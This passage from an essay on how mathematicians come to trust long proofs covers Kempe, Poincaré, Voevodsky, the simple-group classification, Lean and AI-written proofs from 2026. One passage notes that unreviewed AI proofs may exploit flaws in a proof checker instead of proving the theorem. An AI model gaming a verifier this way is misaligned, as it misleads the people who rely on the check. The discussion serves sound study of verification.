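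A reader who had properly understood the original would never accept the variant, since she would know why line 2 needs a minus sign. But the reason is a fact about products of remainders, and by using it she is checking line 6.

The plan also doesn't reveal a premise that the writer used without stating it. Denjoy recalled that geometers had "proved" that any surface that can be spread flat without tearing or folding must be made up of straight lines, like a cylinder or a cone. The young Henri Lebesgue pulled a crumpled handkerchief from his pocket and asked where its straight lines were. The geometers had assumed, without writing it down, that every surface has a tangent plane at each point and that this plane varies continuously. No arrow in a graph of their proof would have represented this assumption.

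### Kempe's two exchanges

The four-colour theorem is the claim that any map on a plane can be coloured with four colours so that countries with a common border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*.

Kempe first showed that every map has a country X with at most five neighbours. He then proposed to remove X, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put X back. This works immediately if X's neighbours use at most three colours. Otherwise he had to free a colour for X by recolouring some of the other countries.

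The argument for a country X with four neighbours is correct. Suppose the neighbours are A, B, C and D, in order, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If no chain of red and green countries connects A to C, swapping red and green throughout the chain that contains A turns A green and frees red for X. If a red-green chain does connect them, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D, so swapping blue and yellow on B's side turns B yellow and frees blue for X.

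With five neighbours, one colour must appear twice, so let A, B, C, D and E be red, blue, yellow, green and blue. In the hard case, a red-yellow chain connects A to C and a red-green chain connects A to D. The red-yellow chain cuts B off from D and E, so Kempe exchanged blue and green in the region containing B. The red-green chain cuts E off from B and C, so he also exchanged blue and yellow in the region containing E. These exchanges turn B green and E yellow, which leaves blue free.

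Each exchange is legitimate by itself. But the two chains can cross at a red country, and then the two regions may share a border. If a green country in B's region touches a yellow one in E's region, the two exchanges turn both blue. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens.

By then the proof had stood for eleven years. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, Kempe won great acclaim for it and published two improved versions, which interested the Edinburgh professor P. G. Tait. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (2002), suggests that the mistake may have gone unnoticed because the paper is almost entirely prose, with sixteen simple diagrams that mostly illustrate definitions, and because Kempe never worked through his argument on a complicated map.

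Finding the error in Kempe's proof by trying an example would also have required the right map. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, turned Kempe's method into a program. It never fails on a map with eight or fewer countries. Five groups then tested it on five larger maps on which it was already known to fail, changing the numbering of the countries, which affects the order in which the program colours them. It failed between about 0.01 per cent and 14 per cent of the time, depending on the map and the details of each group's program. So even someone who had picked one of these maps would probably have seen the method succeed.

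Readers had little reason to suspect an error from the plan of Kempe's proof. The cases are complete, and the argument for five neighbours closely resembles the correct one for four. Avigad recommended that readers who know a similar proof concentrate on the differences, and here that advice would have led them to the error. The argument for five makes two exchanges at once, which the argument for four never needs. Theorem of the Day points out that the two chains Kempe changed share a colour, which cannot happen with four neighbours. But a reader can also take the resemblance as a reason not to check the argument for five.

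### The curve that crosses itself

Poincaré made his most famous mistake in a memoir he submitted in May 1888 for a prize honouring King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway. The memoir concerns the three-body problem, which is to work out how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Poincaré concentrated on a restricted version in which the third body is too light to affect the others, and claimed to prove that this system is stable.

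The judges were Karl Weierstrass, Charles Hermite and Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who edited the journal that would print the winning entry. Rågstedt writes in *From Order to Chaos* that they had trouble following Poincaré's long memoir, which left out many details. They asked for clarifications, and he sent about a hundred pages of notes. They gave him the prize in January 1889. Weierstrass predicted that publication would open a new era in celestial mechanics.

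By that summer, only Edvard Phragmén, who was editing the memoir for the journal, was still raising objections. He asked how anyone could know that certain infinite series converged. Poincaré sent two more notes, which did not satisfy him, and the queries forced Poincaré to go through his arguments in more detail. On 30 November Poincaré telegraphed Mittag-Leffler to stop the presses because of the error, which had gone unnoticed for eighteen months.

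Poincaré's error was in a different part of the memoir from the one Phragmén had asked about. He had studied two surfaces, one made up of motions that approach a certain periodic motion and the other of motions that move away from it. He had assumed that the two join smoothly into one closed surface. No motion could cross that surface, so each would stay within a limited region, and the system would be stable. But the surfaces can cut through each other. In the corrected proof he considered four possible forms of a certain curve and ruled out three. The remaining one, in which the curve crosses itself, had not occurred to him before.

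The memoir's error was a missing case, which a grasp of structure is supposed to catch. But to notice a missing case, a reader must be able to list the cases independently. That is easy for even and odd numbers, but it was very hard for curves of a kind nobody had yet imagined. Poincaré later explained errors in long proofs as the result of forgetting a premise or changing its meaning. That explanation doesn't cover his own mistake, which came from never having thought that such curves were possible.

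Phragmén's doubts about the series also turned out to be right, since Poincaré concluded that they do not converge. A detailed question about one part had exposed an error there and led the author to find a worse one elsewhere. (Poincaré also had to pay for the first printing, which cost about 1,000 kronor more than he had won.)

### Why trusted arguments go unchecked

In a 2014 article for the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his published work. One was in a paper on algebraic geometry he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another mathematician at the institute, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma was false as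 stated.

Voevodsky's other error was in a paper he published with Michael Kapranov in 1989, which claimed to prove an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's about the relation between two classes of mathematical objects. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main result. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the result until the autumn of 2013. He then added a warning to his list of publications that Simpson had shown the main theorem to be false, according to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*.

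Simpson had refuted the conclusion, but he could not say which step in the paper was wrong. Voevodsky thought this was one reason the matter dragged on, because the mistake could equally have been in Simpson's counterexample. Denjoy did better with the doctor's proof because he could test each theorem against an interpretation that everybody already accepted. Voevodsky also blamed his and Kapranov's reputations. Other researchers had doubts and stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two men.

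He did not think the seminars had missed the false lemma by accident. In his experience, hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if its author is trusted and the argument is hard to check and "looks similar to arguments known to be correct". A reader who feels that such an argument must be right is relying on the author's record and the resemblance. Both are evidence, but if every reader relies on them, a hundred readers may have no more evidence than one, and the author can easily assume from the lack of objections that they all checked the argument.

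### Are wrong proofs with good plans usually repaired?

A defender of the bolder reading can reply that if mathematicians can usually repair a wrong proof whose plan is sound, none of this matters much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

The flawed variant supports this reply. If the writer takes N = (2·p₁···pₙ)² + 1 instead, the four-part plan works, because every odd prime that divides a square plus one leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. If the list contains only 5, for example, N is 101, which is prime and leaves remainder 1. But that fact needs its own proof, which is considerably harder than the line it replaces.

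Kempe's case also supports it, up to a point. Heawood saved enough of the argument to prove that every map can be coloured with five colours. The only hard case is then a country with five neighbours in five different colours, and one exchange at a time is sufficient. Kempe's plan for four colours was also right. As the historian Robin Wilson explains, it is enough to find a set of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one, and any colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to each of them, if necessary after some exchanges. Kempe's set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five borders, and his argument failed only for those with five. Others replaced that case with larger arrangements, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof with the help of a computer.

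A reader who was convinced by Kempe's plan in 1885 was therefore right about the theorem. But if she expected somebody to fill any gap fairly soon, she was wrong, because nobody did in her lifetime. Haken had another plan that he nearly completed. He reduced Poincaré's conjecture about spheres to 200 cases and settled 198 of them. The conjecture is true, but the eventual proof took a completely different route.

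Voevodsky replaced his false lemma with a weaker and more complicated one, which was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006. He also described a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which a mistake in the first lemma left almost all of the claims without proof. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with thirty pages, became public in 1993 and took many more years to be accepted.

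The other two cases count against the reply. Poincaré submitted a revised memoir within six weeks of his telegram. Much of the original survived, including his work on periodic motions, but the claim of stability did not. The crossing surfaces allow irregular motions that we now call chaotic, and this discovery made the memoir famous. The main theorem of the 1989 paper was false.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often repairs succeed, because people remember them for being unusual, and nobody can count the errors that remain undiscovered. The cases do show that "sound plan" is hard to define usefully. If a plan counts as sound only when somebody eventually completes it, the reply is true by definition and doesn't help a reader who has to judge the plan in advance. If a plan counts as sound when it convinces competent people beforehand, then Poincaré's was sound in January 1889, even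 though its conclusion was false.

A successful repair may also come too late for people who relied on the part that changed. Anyone who had used Voevodsky's lemma as he first stated it had to find out whether the weaker version was enough. His own applications still held, but he could not have known that until he had the new lemma. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) that he worried about mistakes accumulating as mathematics grows larger and more complex, since a flaw in one proof affects every proof that relies on it.

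## Dividing the checking among people and proof-checking programs

When a proof is too long for one person to check, several people can each check a part, but this can introduce errors where the parts meet. Suppose Anna checks lines 1 to 7 of the proof about primes, and Ben checks lines 8 and 9, wrongly taking p₁, …, pₙ to be a list of all the primes. Ben makes the same mistake as Poincaré's forgetful reader, though neither he nor Anna has forgotten anything, and neither will find anything wrong.

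There are many chances for this in published mathematics. Commelin and Topaz (2023) mention in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that Hassler Whitney called a function smooth if its first derivative is continuous. Most mathematicians now require derivatives of every order, so a "smooth" function taken from one of Whitney's lemmas may have fewer derivatives than the reader expects.

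### The classification of finite simple groups

The best-known proof divided up in this way is the classification of finite simple groups. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of three broad families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

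More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), a philosophical study that draws on Alma Steingart's history of the project, describes a close network with nobody in charge. Daniel Gorenstein came closest to managing it, proposing a sixteen-step plan in 1971. Around 1980 he estimated that the proof filled 5,000 to 10,000 pages across 300 to 500 papers. By 1994 the estimate had grown to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, and nobody has read them all.

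Even the reviewers did not follow some of the papers in full. Paul Fong wrote that he had neither read nor followed all the details of a 260-page paper from 1970. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and when an interviewer asked him about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof to February 1981. But the argument for one class, the quasithin groups, relied on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap only in 2004, in two volumes totaling about a thousand pages.

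The proof also contains many smaller mistakes, which group theorists call local errors. Experts can correct these with known techniques without changing the result. It is less clear how anyone can be sure that all the remaining errors are local. If each of 400 papers had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a more serious error, the chance that none did would be less than 2 per cent. Group theorists therefore needed either much more reliable papers or further evidence to be confident in the theorem.

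They argued that so many people had studied simple groups from so many directions that somebody would have noticed a serious error or a missing group. This is good reasoning if competent people are still looking, would recognize the error and would make it public. In 1981, though, the quasithin case was still missing. Mathematicians who find a mistake usually write to the author instead of publishing it, so others may never hear of it. And a missing group might be very hard to find. David Goldschmidt once asked John Thompson, one of the main contributors, to imagine that he had died and St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found the one group the classification had missed. Thompson said he would have no chance.

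In the early 1980s Gorenstein and others began a second-generation proof to correct the local errors, revise the early papers using later ideas, and make clear how the parts connect. The project also publishes some results that the experts all knew but had never written down. In 2015 Smith explained why the work was urgent: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." The team expected the proof to fill eleven volumes and 3,000 to 4,000 pages. Eight volumes had come out by 2021, all with Gorenstein as a posthumous author.

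Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is less confident about the theorem. He has complained that the proof available to outsiders still seems to rely on papers that cite other papers that were never published.

### Can a group know a proof?

Anyone can know that the classification theorem is true by learning it from reliable people. To know the proof, a person has to understand its main steps and be able to carry out most of them. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* concludes that no individual knows the proof in this sense, but that group theorists collectively do, much as NASA knows how to build a space shuttle although its programmers cannot make the fuel. Perhaps a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview of how the parts fitted together.

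A proof is surveyable if a person can read through and check it. The study uses O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can go through each of its steps in some order, and globally surveyable if someone can see how its parts fit together. A reader who only confirms each syllogism surveys the proof locally. Poincaré's glance at the whole is a way of surveying it globally. According to the study, a community can survey a proof both ways, because its members can divide among themselves both the steps and the knowledge of how the parts fit together.

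This is convincing for the steps. If competent people have checked every step, and they all read the statements in the same sense, it doesn't matter how many people did the checking. An overview is harder to divide. Suppose part A of a proof uses a result from part B, B uses one from C, and C uses one from A. The proof is circular, but someone who knows only how A and B fit together will see nothing wrong, and neither will someone who knows only about B and C or only about C and A.

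The study also defines surveyability by what a community could do, and leaves open whether group theorists have ever had all the understanding this requires. Some contributors had died by 2004, when Aschbacher and Smith filled the gap. If nobody alive then understood those contributors' parts, the study suggests counting the dead as members of the community. That may be a fair use of the word "know", but a reader who gets stuck on one of those papers needs a living person to ask.

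### The four-colour theorem as an experiment

Appel and Haken divided their proof of the four-colour theorem between people and a computer. Their version of Kempe's plan used 1,834 arrangements of countries. For each one, the computer had to confirm that a colouring of the rest of the map can always be adapted to include it. Duede and Davey write in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that this took more than a month of continuous computing, and that the resulting proof is too long for a person to check step by step.

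In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had changed mathematics. A proof, he wrote, is something that "can be looked over, reviewed, verified by a rational agent". A mathematician surveys all of it and so comes to know the conclusion. He counted the 255-page proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson, part of the classification, as surveyable, so length alone did not worry him. But no mathematician had surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Anyone who accepted the theorem therefore relied on a further premise, that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. This premise is about equipment, so only experience can support it, and whatever depends on it is empirical too. Tymoczko agreed that people knew the four-colour theorem, but he thought they knew it partly by experiment.

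Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what a proof is. On his view, mathematicians had found a new means of checking, and the concept of proof had stayed the same. This fits the formal notion of a derivation, which is defined without reference to a reader. But Tymoczko could agree about what a proof is and still ask how anyone knows that this one is correct.

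Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the knowledge was empirical but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two large numbers by hand also has to trust that she made no mistakes, and so does everyone who uses her answer. The classification illustrates their point, because anyone who cites it relies on the accuracy of over a hundred people.

In a 1998 paper on computer proof, Burge denied that relying on a computer makes knowledge of a theorem empirical. He extended his view that relying on memory adds no premise about memory to an argument. He held that Appel and Haken inferred their theorem from mathematical reasoning that the computer had carried out for them, with no premise about the reliability of computers. In his terms, memory and such a computer are resources for rationality, which a person may trust unless she has reason not to. A thermometer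 is not such a resource, because relying on it goes beyond reasoning. Engineers have to test a computer before anyone uses it, but Duede and Davey, who defend Burge, answer that the tests establish only that the machine can do our reasoning for us and do not become part of the argument.

Duede and Davey add the condition that the computer's work must be transparent to its users, meaning that they understand the procedure and how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken met this condition, but most people who cite the four-colour theorem have never seen the program. They know the theorem by testimony, as they know the classification. So even if Burge is right, his argument applies to few of the people who believe the theorem.

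Settling whether the knowledge is a priori would not show how often such programs go wrong, just as it would not show how often memory does. Mathematicians addressed the risk of error by proving the result again. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new computer proof that needed only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in the proof assistant Coq.

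### Programs that nobody understands

Duede and Davey are mainly concerned with neural networks. People can inspect every number in a trained network but generally can't say what procedure it follows. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has been trained to judge whether four colours are enough for a given map and has never made a mistake in tests. If it approved all of Appel and Haken's cases, a mathematician would have strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem. But she could not claim that the network had done her reasoning for her, because she would have no idea what it had done. Burge said much the same about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

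An opaque system can produce results that people can check. Duede and Davey's example is a set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points sum to zero modulo 3. The largest known set had 496 points. Researchers had a language model write programs to generate such sets, scored the programs, and fed earlier ones back to the model to improve on. This eventually produced a set of 512 points. Duede and Davey write that a mathematician can easily check the result. Without a shortcut, she would have to confirm for each of 130,816 pairs of points that the third point needed to make the sum zero is not in the set. She would probably use a program for this, but it could be a simple one that she understood.

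Duede and Davey propose the same remedy for a proof that is too long to read. The opaque system writes its proof in a formal language, and a transparent program checks each inference. If the program finds no errors, they argue, its users have a priori knowledge of the theorem, even though nobody understands how the system produced the proof or could check it by hand.

### How a kernel checks a proof

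Lean is a proof assistant that works this way. The user writes the theorem in Lean's formal language. Lean then displays a goal, made up of the statement to prove and the facts available to prove it. At line 7 of the proof about primes, the available facts would be lines 3 to 6, and the goal would be that N has a prime factor with remainder 3. The user types a command, for example to start a proof by contradiction, and Lean replaces the goal with any goals still left to prove. When no goals remain, Lean has assembled a complete derivation, including the small steps that a human author would leave out.

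The kernel then checks that each step of this derivation uses a rule correctly, given the definitions and the earlier theorems. It does not use the plan of the proof. Accidental bugs in the commands that built the derivation matter little, because the kernel checks the commands' output. The commands can therefore be long, complicated programs, while the part people have to trust stays small.

Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, Lean keeps only the fact that its proof is valid. Commelin and Topaz contrast this with human authors, who often cite "the proof of" a lemma because the proof shows more than the lemma states. In Lean, anything a later proof needs must have its own statement or definition. Lean thus requires the kind of separation that Lamport and Avigad recommended to human authors. Anna and Ben cannot mean different things by p₁, …, pₙ if both their parts use the same formal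 definition. The circular proof with parts A, B and C would also fail, since a finished proof can use only theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

A proof's length makes checking much harder for a person than for a kernel. A longer proof takes the kernel more computing time, but checking each step still requires only the statements that step uses. A person can also make a mistake at any step, whereas a kernel applies a rule the same way each time, so if it handles a certain kind of step correctly once, it will do so every time.

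The main danger is a bug that only an unusual step would trigger. If there is one chance in a thousand that the kernel has a bug that would let through a false step in a particular proof, its result for that proof is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be right, however many steps the proof has. A longer proof may contain more unusual steps, so the risk can rise somewhat with length, but it doesn't accumulate with each step as a reader's risk of error does.

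### What the user still has to trust

Lean's reference manual describes four checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | What it establishes or catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks beside the theorem | The kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports | That the imported theorems have complete proofs and use no false axioms |
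| A list of the axioms used | Finds unfinished proofs and added axioms, including those in imported files | That the authors of the imported files were honest |
| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches some bugs in how Lean keeps its records, and theorems that somebody added without a check | That nobody tampered with the stored files or changed how Lean reads the statement |
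| comparator, which builds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with a separate statement | Protects against an author who tries to deceive the system | Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the isolation and the separate statement |

Most Lean proofs use three standard axioms, which the manual describes as benign. The tick marks alone can mislead, because they appear even if the theorem depends on a lemma whose proof is unfinished.

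The manual recommends different checks for honest authors, who may make mistakes, and malicious ones, who try to get around the system. It puts unreviewed AI proofs in the malicious category, presumably because a program that searches for anything the checker will accept might find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. This bears on Duede and Davey's argument. On Burge's account, a person may trust a resource only while she has no reason to doubt it. An unreviewed AI proof gives her some reason to doubt the ordinary check, so she may need the stricter checks before she is entitled to rely on the result.

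None of these checks can confirm that the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. A formalization is a version of a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant, and correspondence is its agreement with the ordinary-language original. Suppose somebody formalizes the theorem about primes as "for every n there is a number p greater than n such that, if p is prime, then p leaves remainder 3". They meant that p is prime and leaves remainder 3. Any p greater than n that isn't prime, such as 4(n + 1), satisfies the formal version, so the kernel will accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about primes.

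### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, worked out one of his most important proofs during a week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. By Thursday afternoon only one piece was missing, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, and he went out with friends that night. He finished the proof on Friday despite a hangover, because he didn't think he could rebuild it in his mind after the weekend.

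The theorem is part of a project by Scholze and Dustin Clausen to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for the study of continuity, with objects they call condensed sets. It concerns Ext groups, which measure the ways to combine two objects into a larger one. Scholze proved that the relevant Ext groups are zero, which showed that real functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions, still works in the new setting.

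In December 2020 Scholze publicly challenged Lean users to check the theorem, and in *Liquid tensor experiment* he explained why he still had doubts. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and every study group he knew of had stopped short of this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He wrote that for a result this important, "being 99.9% sure is not enough".

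Scholze also worried that he could convince people of a wrong argument. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, his proof of a well-known conjecture convinced some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake. Voevodsky had a similar experience, in which a trusted author's technical argument went unchecked for years.

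Memory was also a problem. In a passage that Commelin and Topaz quote, Scholze recalled that while looking for the proof he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'", meaning his working memory. He thought readers would have the same trouble.

Johan Commelin, who later led the project with Adam Topaz, began with the part that worried Scholze most, a technical result called Theorem 9.4. Just writing its statement in Lean took him a month. He then posted pieces of the proof online, and about fifteen people contributed. Lean allows the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof or definition, so one person could use a lemma that another had not yet proved. Each contributor could work on the goal on the screen using only the definitions and lemmas relevant to it. Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on a result called Gordan's lemma because it was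 close to his field.

A shared document linked the ordinary proof to the Lean code, and a dependency graph showed what remained to be done. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2022), contributors did not need to understand the big picture, because the software ensured that everything fitted together. In the classification, a few experts had to know how the parts fitted together, and the others had to trust them.

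The group finished Theorem 9.4 at the end of May 2021. Deriving the main theorem from it took another year, and the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) dates the completion to 14 July 2022.

### What Scholze learned

In June 2021, after the group had finished Theorem 9.4, Scholze reported that his proof was correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions" (quoted in Commelin's slides for his talk *Liquid Tensor Experiment*). A subtlety about quotient norms, which measure size after certain elements are treated as zero, had left him "sweating a little bit", and a hypothesis of one lemma also had a problem. Both needed only small changes, but they were the kind of oversight he had worried about. The proof depends on a delicate choice of constants and might have failed if one of them had needed to be very different.

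He also learned why the proof works. When he issued the challenge, he did not understand why the argument had to move from the real numbers to a certain ring of series. Formalizing Gordan's lemma required a lot of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the line segment between any two of their points, and this made him realize that the key step was to turn a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

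Scholze had therefore found a proof, and held most of it in his head for a week, without knowing the reason for one of the main choices in it. By Hamami and Morris's standard, he did not fully understand it. Poincaré would perhaps have expected such a proof to strain the memory. The step-by-step work helped Scholze see the structure, but only because he was thinking about why Gordan's lemma was there. He could not have learned this just from whether the kernel accepted the proof.

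When Scholze was asked who understood the proof besides its authors, he answered, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin." Commelin said that his understanding had grown gradually during the project, with a lot of help from Lean. Slides by the developers of Lean (2026) say the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. This was probably true of most contributors.

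### More than a thousand definitions

The final theorem takes only a few lines of Lean and looks much like Scholze's original. But those lines depend on more than a thousand definitions, and Commelin considered it unrealistic to check them all by hand. He and Topaz remark that evil contributors could have defined Ext as always zero, which would have made the theorem trivial. An honest mistake in a definition could have a similar effect.

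The team therefore wrote five short files of examples, which the Lean community calls sanity checks. The examples show that the main objects in the theorem behave as mathematicians expect. One confirms that a particular Ext group has its known nonzero value, which would be impossible if Ext had been defined as always zero.

Commelin and Topaz call this abductive reasoning, because the best explanation for a definition that behaves correctly in well-chosen cases is that it is correct. They point out that mathematicians have long judged whole proofs this way, whereas here only the definitions need it. That leaves much less to judge, but the examples can still miss an error. Line 6 of the flawed proof about primes that leave remainder 1 was false, yet it passed every test with an odd number of factors.

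Scholze agreed that checking the definitions was not feasible for this project. He thought it was easier to convince a person that an argument contains enough ideas to yield a proof than to make them certain that every definition in the statement is right. During the first half of the project, he saw the contributors follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips, which "radically changed" his confidence. The second half, which produced the complete formal theorem, did not increase his confidence further, although he joked that it was already at 100 per cent.

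## Machine-written proofs of 2026 that no reader can hold

Scholze had written the manuscript that Commelin's group formalized. In 2026, AI companies began to publish proofs for which programs had written both the manuscript and the Lean code. To rely on such a proof, a reader needs to know whether the formal steps are valid, whether the formal theorem is the one the company announced, whether the manuscript and the code contain the same argument, and whether anybody understands the ideas. In four prominent cases, including one where the original proof was human, different people and programs addressed these questions.

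| Proof | Formal steps | Formal theorem | Match with the written proof | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Lean, except for two older theorems | Less important, since people checked a written proof | Less important, for the same reason | Nine mathematicians worked them out |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August) | Lean and two outside programs | One line, written by people | Mostly left to the AI agents | Known since the 1990s |
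| Navier–Stokes (September) | Lean | Outside mathematicians accept it | Three researchers found differences in two places | Specialists are still working them out |
| Yang–Mills (October) | Lean | Five physicists, with tests of their own | The same five physicists | The five do not claim full understanding |

### Accepted but hardly read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a motion that starts smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the answer is no.

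*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), which analyses OpenAI's construction, restates the main theorem: for any viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a limited region and for a limited time, under which the equations have a solution that is smooth until time 1 and then breaks down at a single point. In OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks, so that its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

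The prize problem has four versions, and OpenAI claimed to have settled two of them, (C) and (D). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that version (C) requires smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which every smooth solution of bounded energy breaks down. So besides a solution that breaks down, the proof needs a uniqueness result to rule out another that starts the same way, under the same force, and stays smooth.

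About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean formalization. The written proof has 166 pages. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that OpenAI put the written proof and the formalization online, with the code in a public repository. Anyone with a suitable computer can therefore repeat the check.

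Two weeks later, several mathematicians told NPR that the manuscript was virtually unreadable (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into others. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. But Gómez-Serrano also said there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct, because the Lean code had compiled, meaning Lean had accepted it.

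This is a reasonable basis for believing the theorem, provided that people confirm the formal theorem is the intended one, a condition Quanta Magazine noted in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That should be manageable for Navier–Stokes, because the statement is about derivatives, integrals and smooth functions, and many people have used the definitions of these in Lean's main library.

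Specialists also had some idea of where the argument came from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution by itself. In their version, the force needed to combine the layers was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and the remaining difficulty was to make it smooth. (Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems, disputes OpenAI's account of how independent its work was from his.)

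The episode also changed what some mathematicians treat as a finished result. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, described Lean as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they write an explanation. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### Four extra derivatives or five

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, published on 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code and showed that the two differ in at least two places. Lean's check of the code therefore does not verify the written proof.

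The first difference is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F and its derivatives in terms of F and its derivatives. F is a smooth function with average value zero on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and Nφ is the rate at which φ changes in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1).

To solve the equation, one writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and divides the coefficient of each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, this number is zero only for the pair (0, 0), which the zero average excludes. It can still be small, as for k = (12, −5), where it is about −0.03. Ignoring the constant, dividing by it multiplies the size of that coefficient by about 34. The division enlarges any coefficient by a factor of at most a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

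To bound φ and its first m derivatives, the paper's argument requires bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. With these bounds, the coefficients of F shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of φ removes m powers of 1 + |k| from this decay, and the division removes one more, which leaves terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions such terms have a finite sum, which gives the bound.

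The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that requires four derivatives to make the terms shrink like a fourth power, so that their sum is finite. The division still requires one derivative, so the total is m + 5.

The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about F. For example, when m = 0 and F = cos(2000πy₁)/(2000π)⁴, F and its first four derivatives never exceed 1 in size, but its fifth derivative reaches about 6,283. The paper's bound on φ is a fixed constant in this case, while the Lean bound is more than six thousand times another constant. Bastounis and colleagues found the same requirement of m + 5 derivatives in related theorems elsewhere in the code.

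For this lemma, the mismatch is probably harmless. The paper's argument is short enough to check by hand and seems right, given its bound on the division. The Lean proof also needs only the weaker estimate to reach the final theorem. But the paper's argument is the only support for the bound with m + 4 derivatives. The kernel has not checked that bound, so the code would have compiled even if it were false.

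### The same lemma by another route

The second difference is in the uniqueness part. Let w be the difference between the velocities of two solutions with the same force and the same start. To show that w is zero, both proofs bound an effect of the pressure near the edge of a large region of radius R.

In the paper this bound depends on R and on one measure of the size of w, while in Lean it also depends on how sharply w changes from place to place. The paper's inequality relating the two measures runs in the wrong direction to turn the Lean bound into the paper's. To prove the bound, the paper cites a general theorem about the operators that relate pressure to velocity, whereas the Lean proof combines an easier special case with another standard inequality. The Lean bound also holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

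If uniqueness holds for these solutions, then w is zero and the paper's bound is true, because both sides are zero. This does not support the paper's argument, which uses the bound before showing that w is zero.

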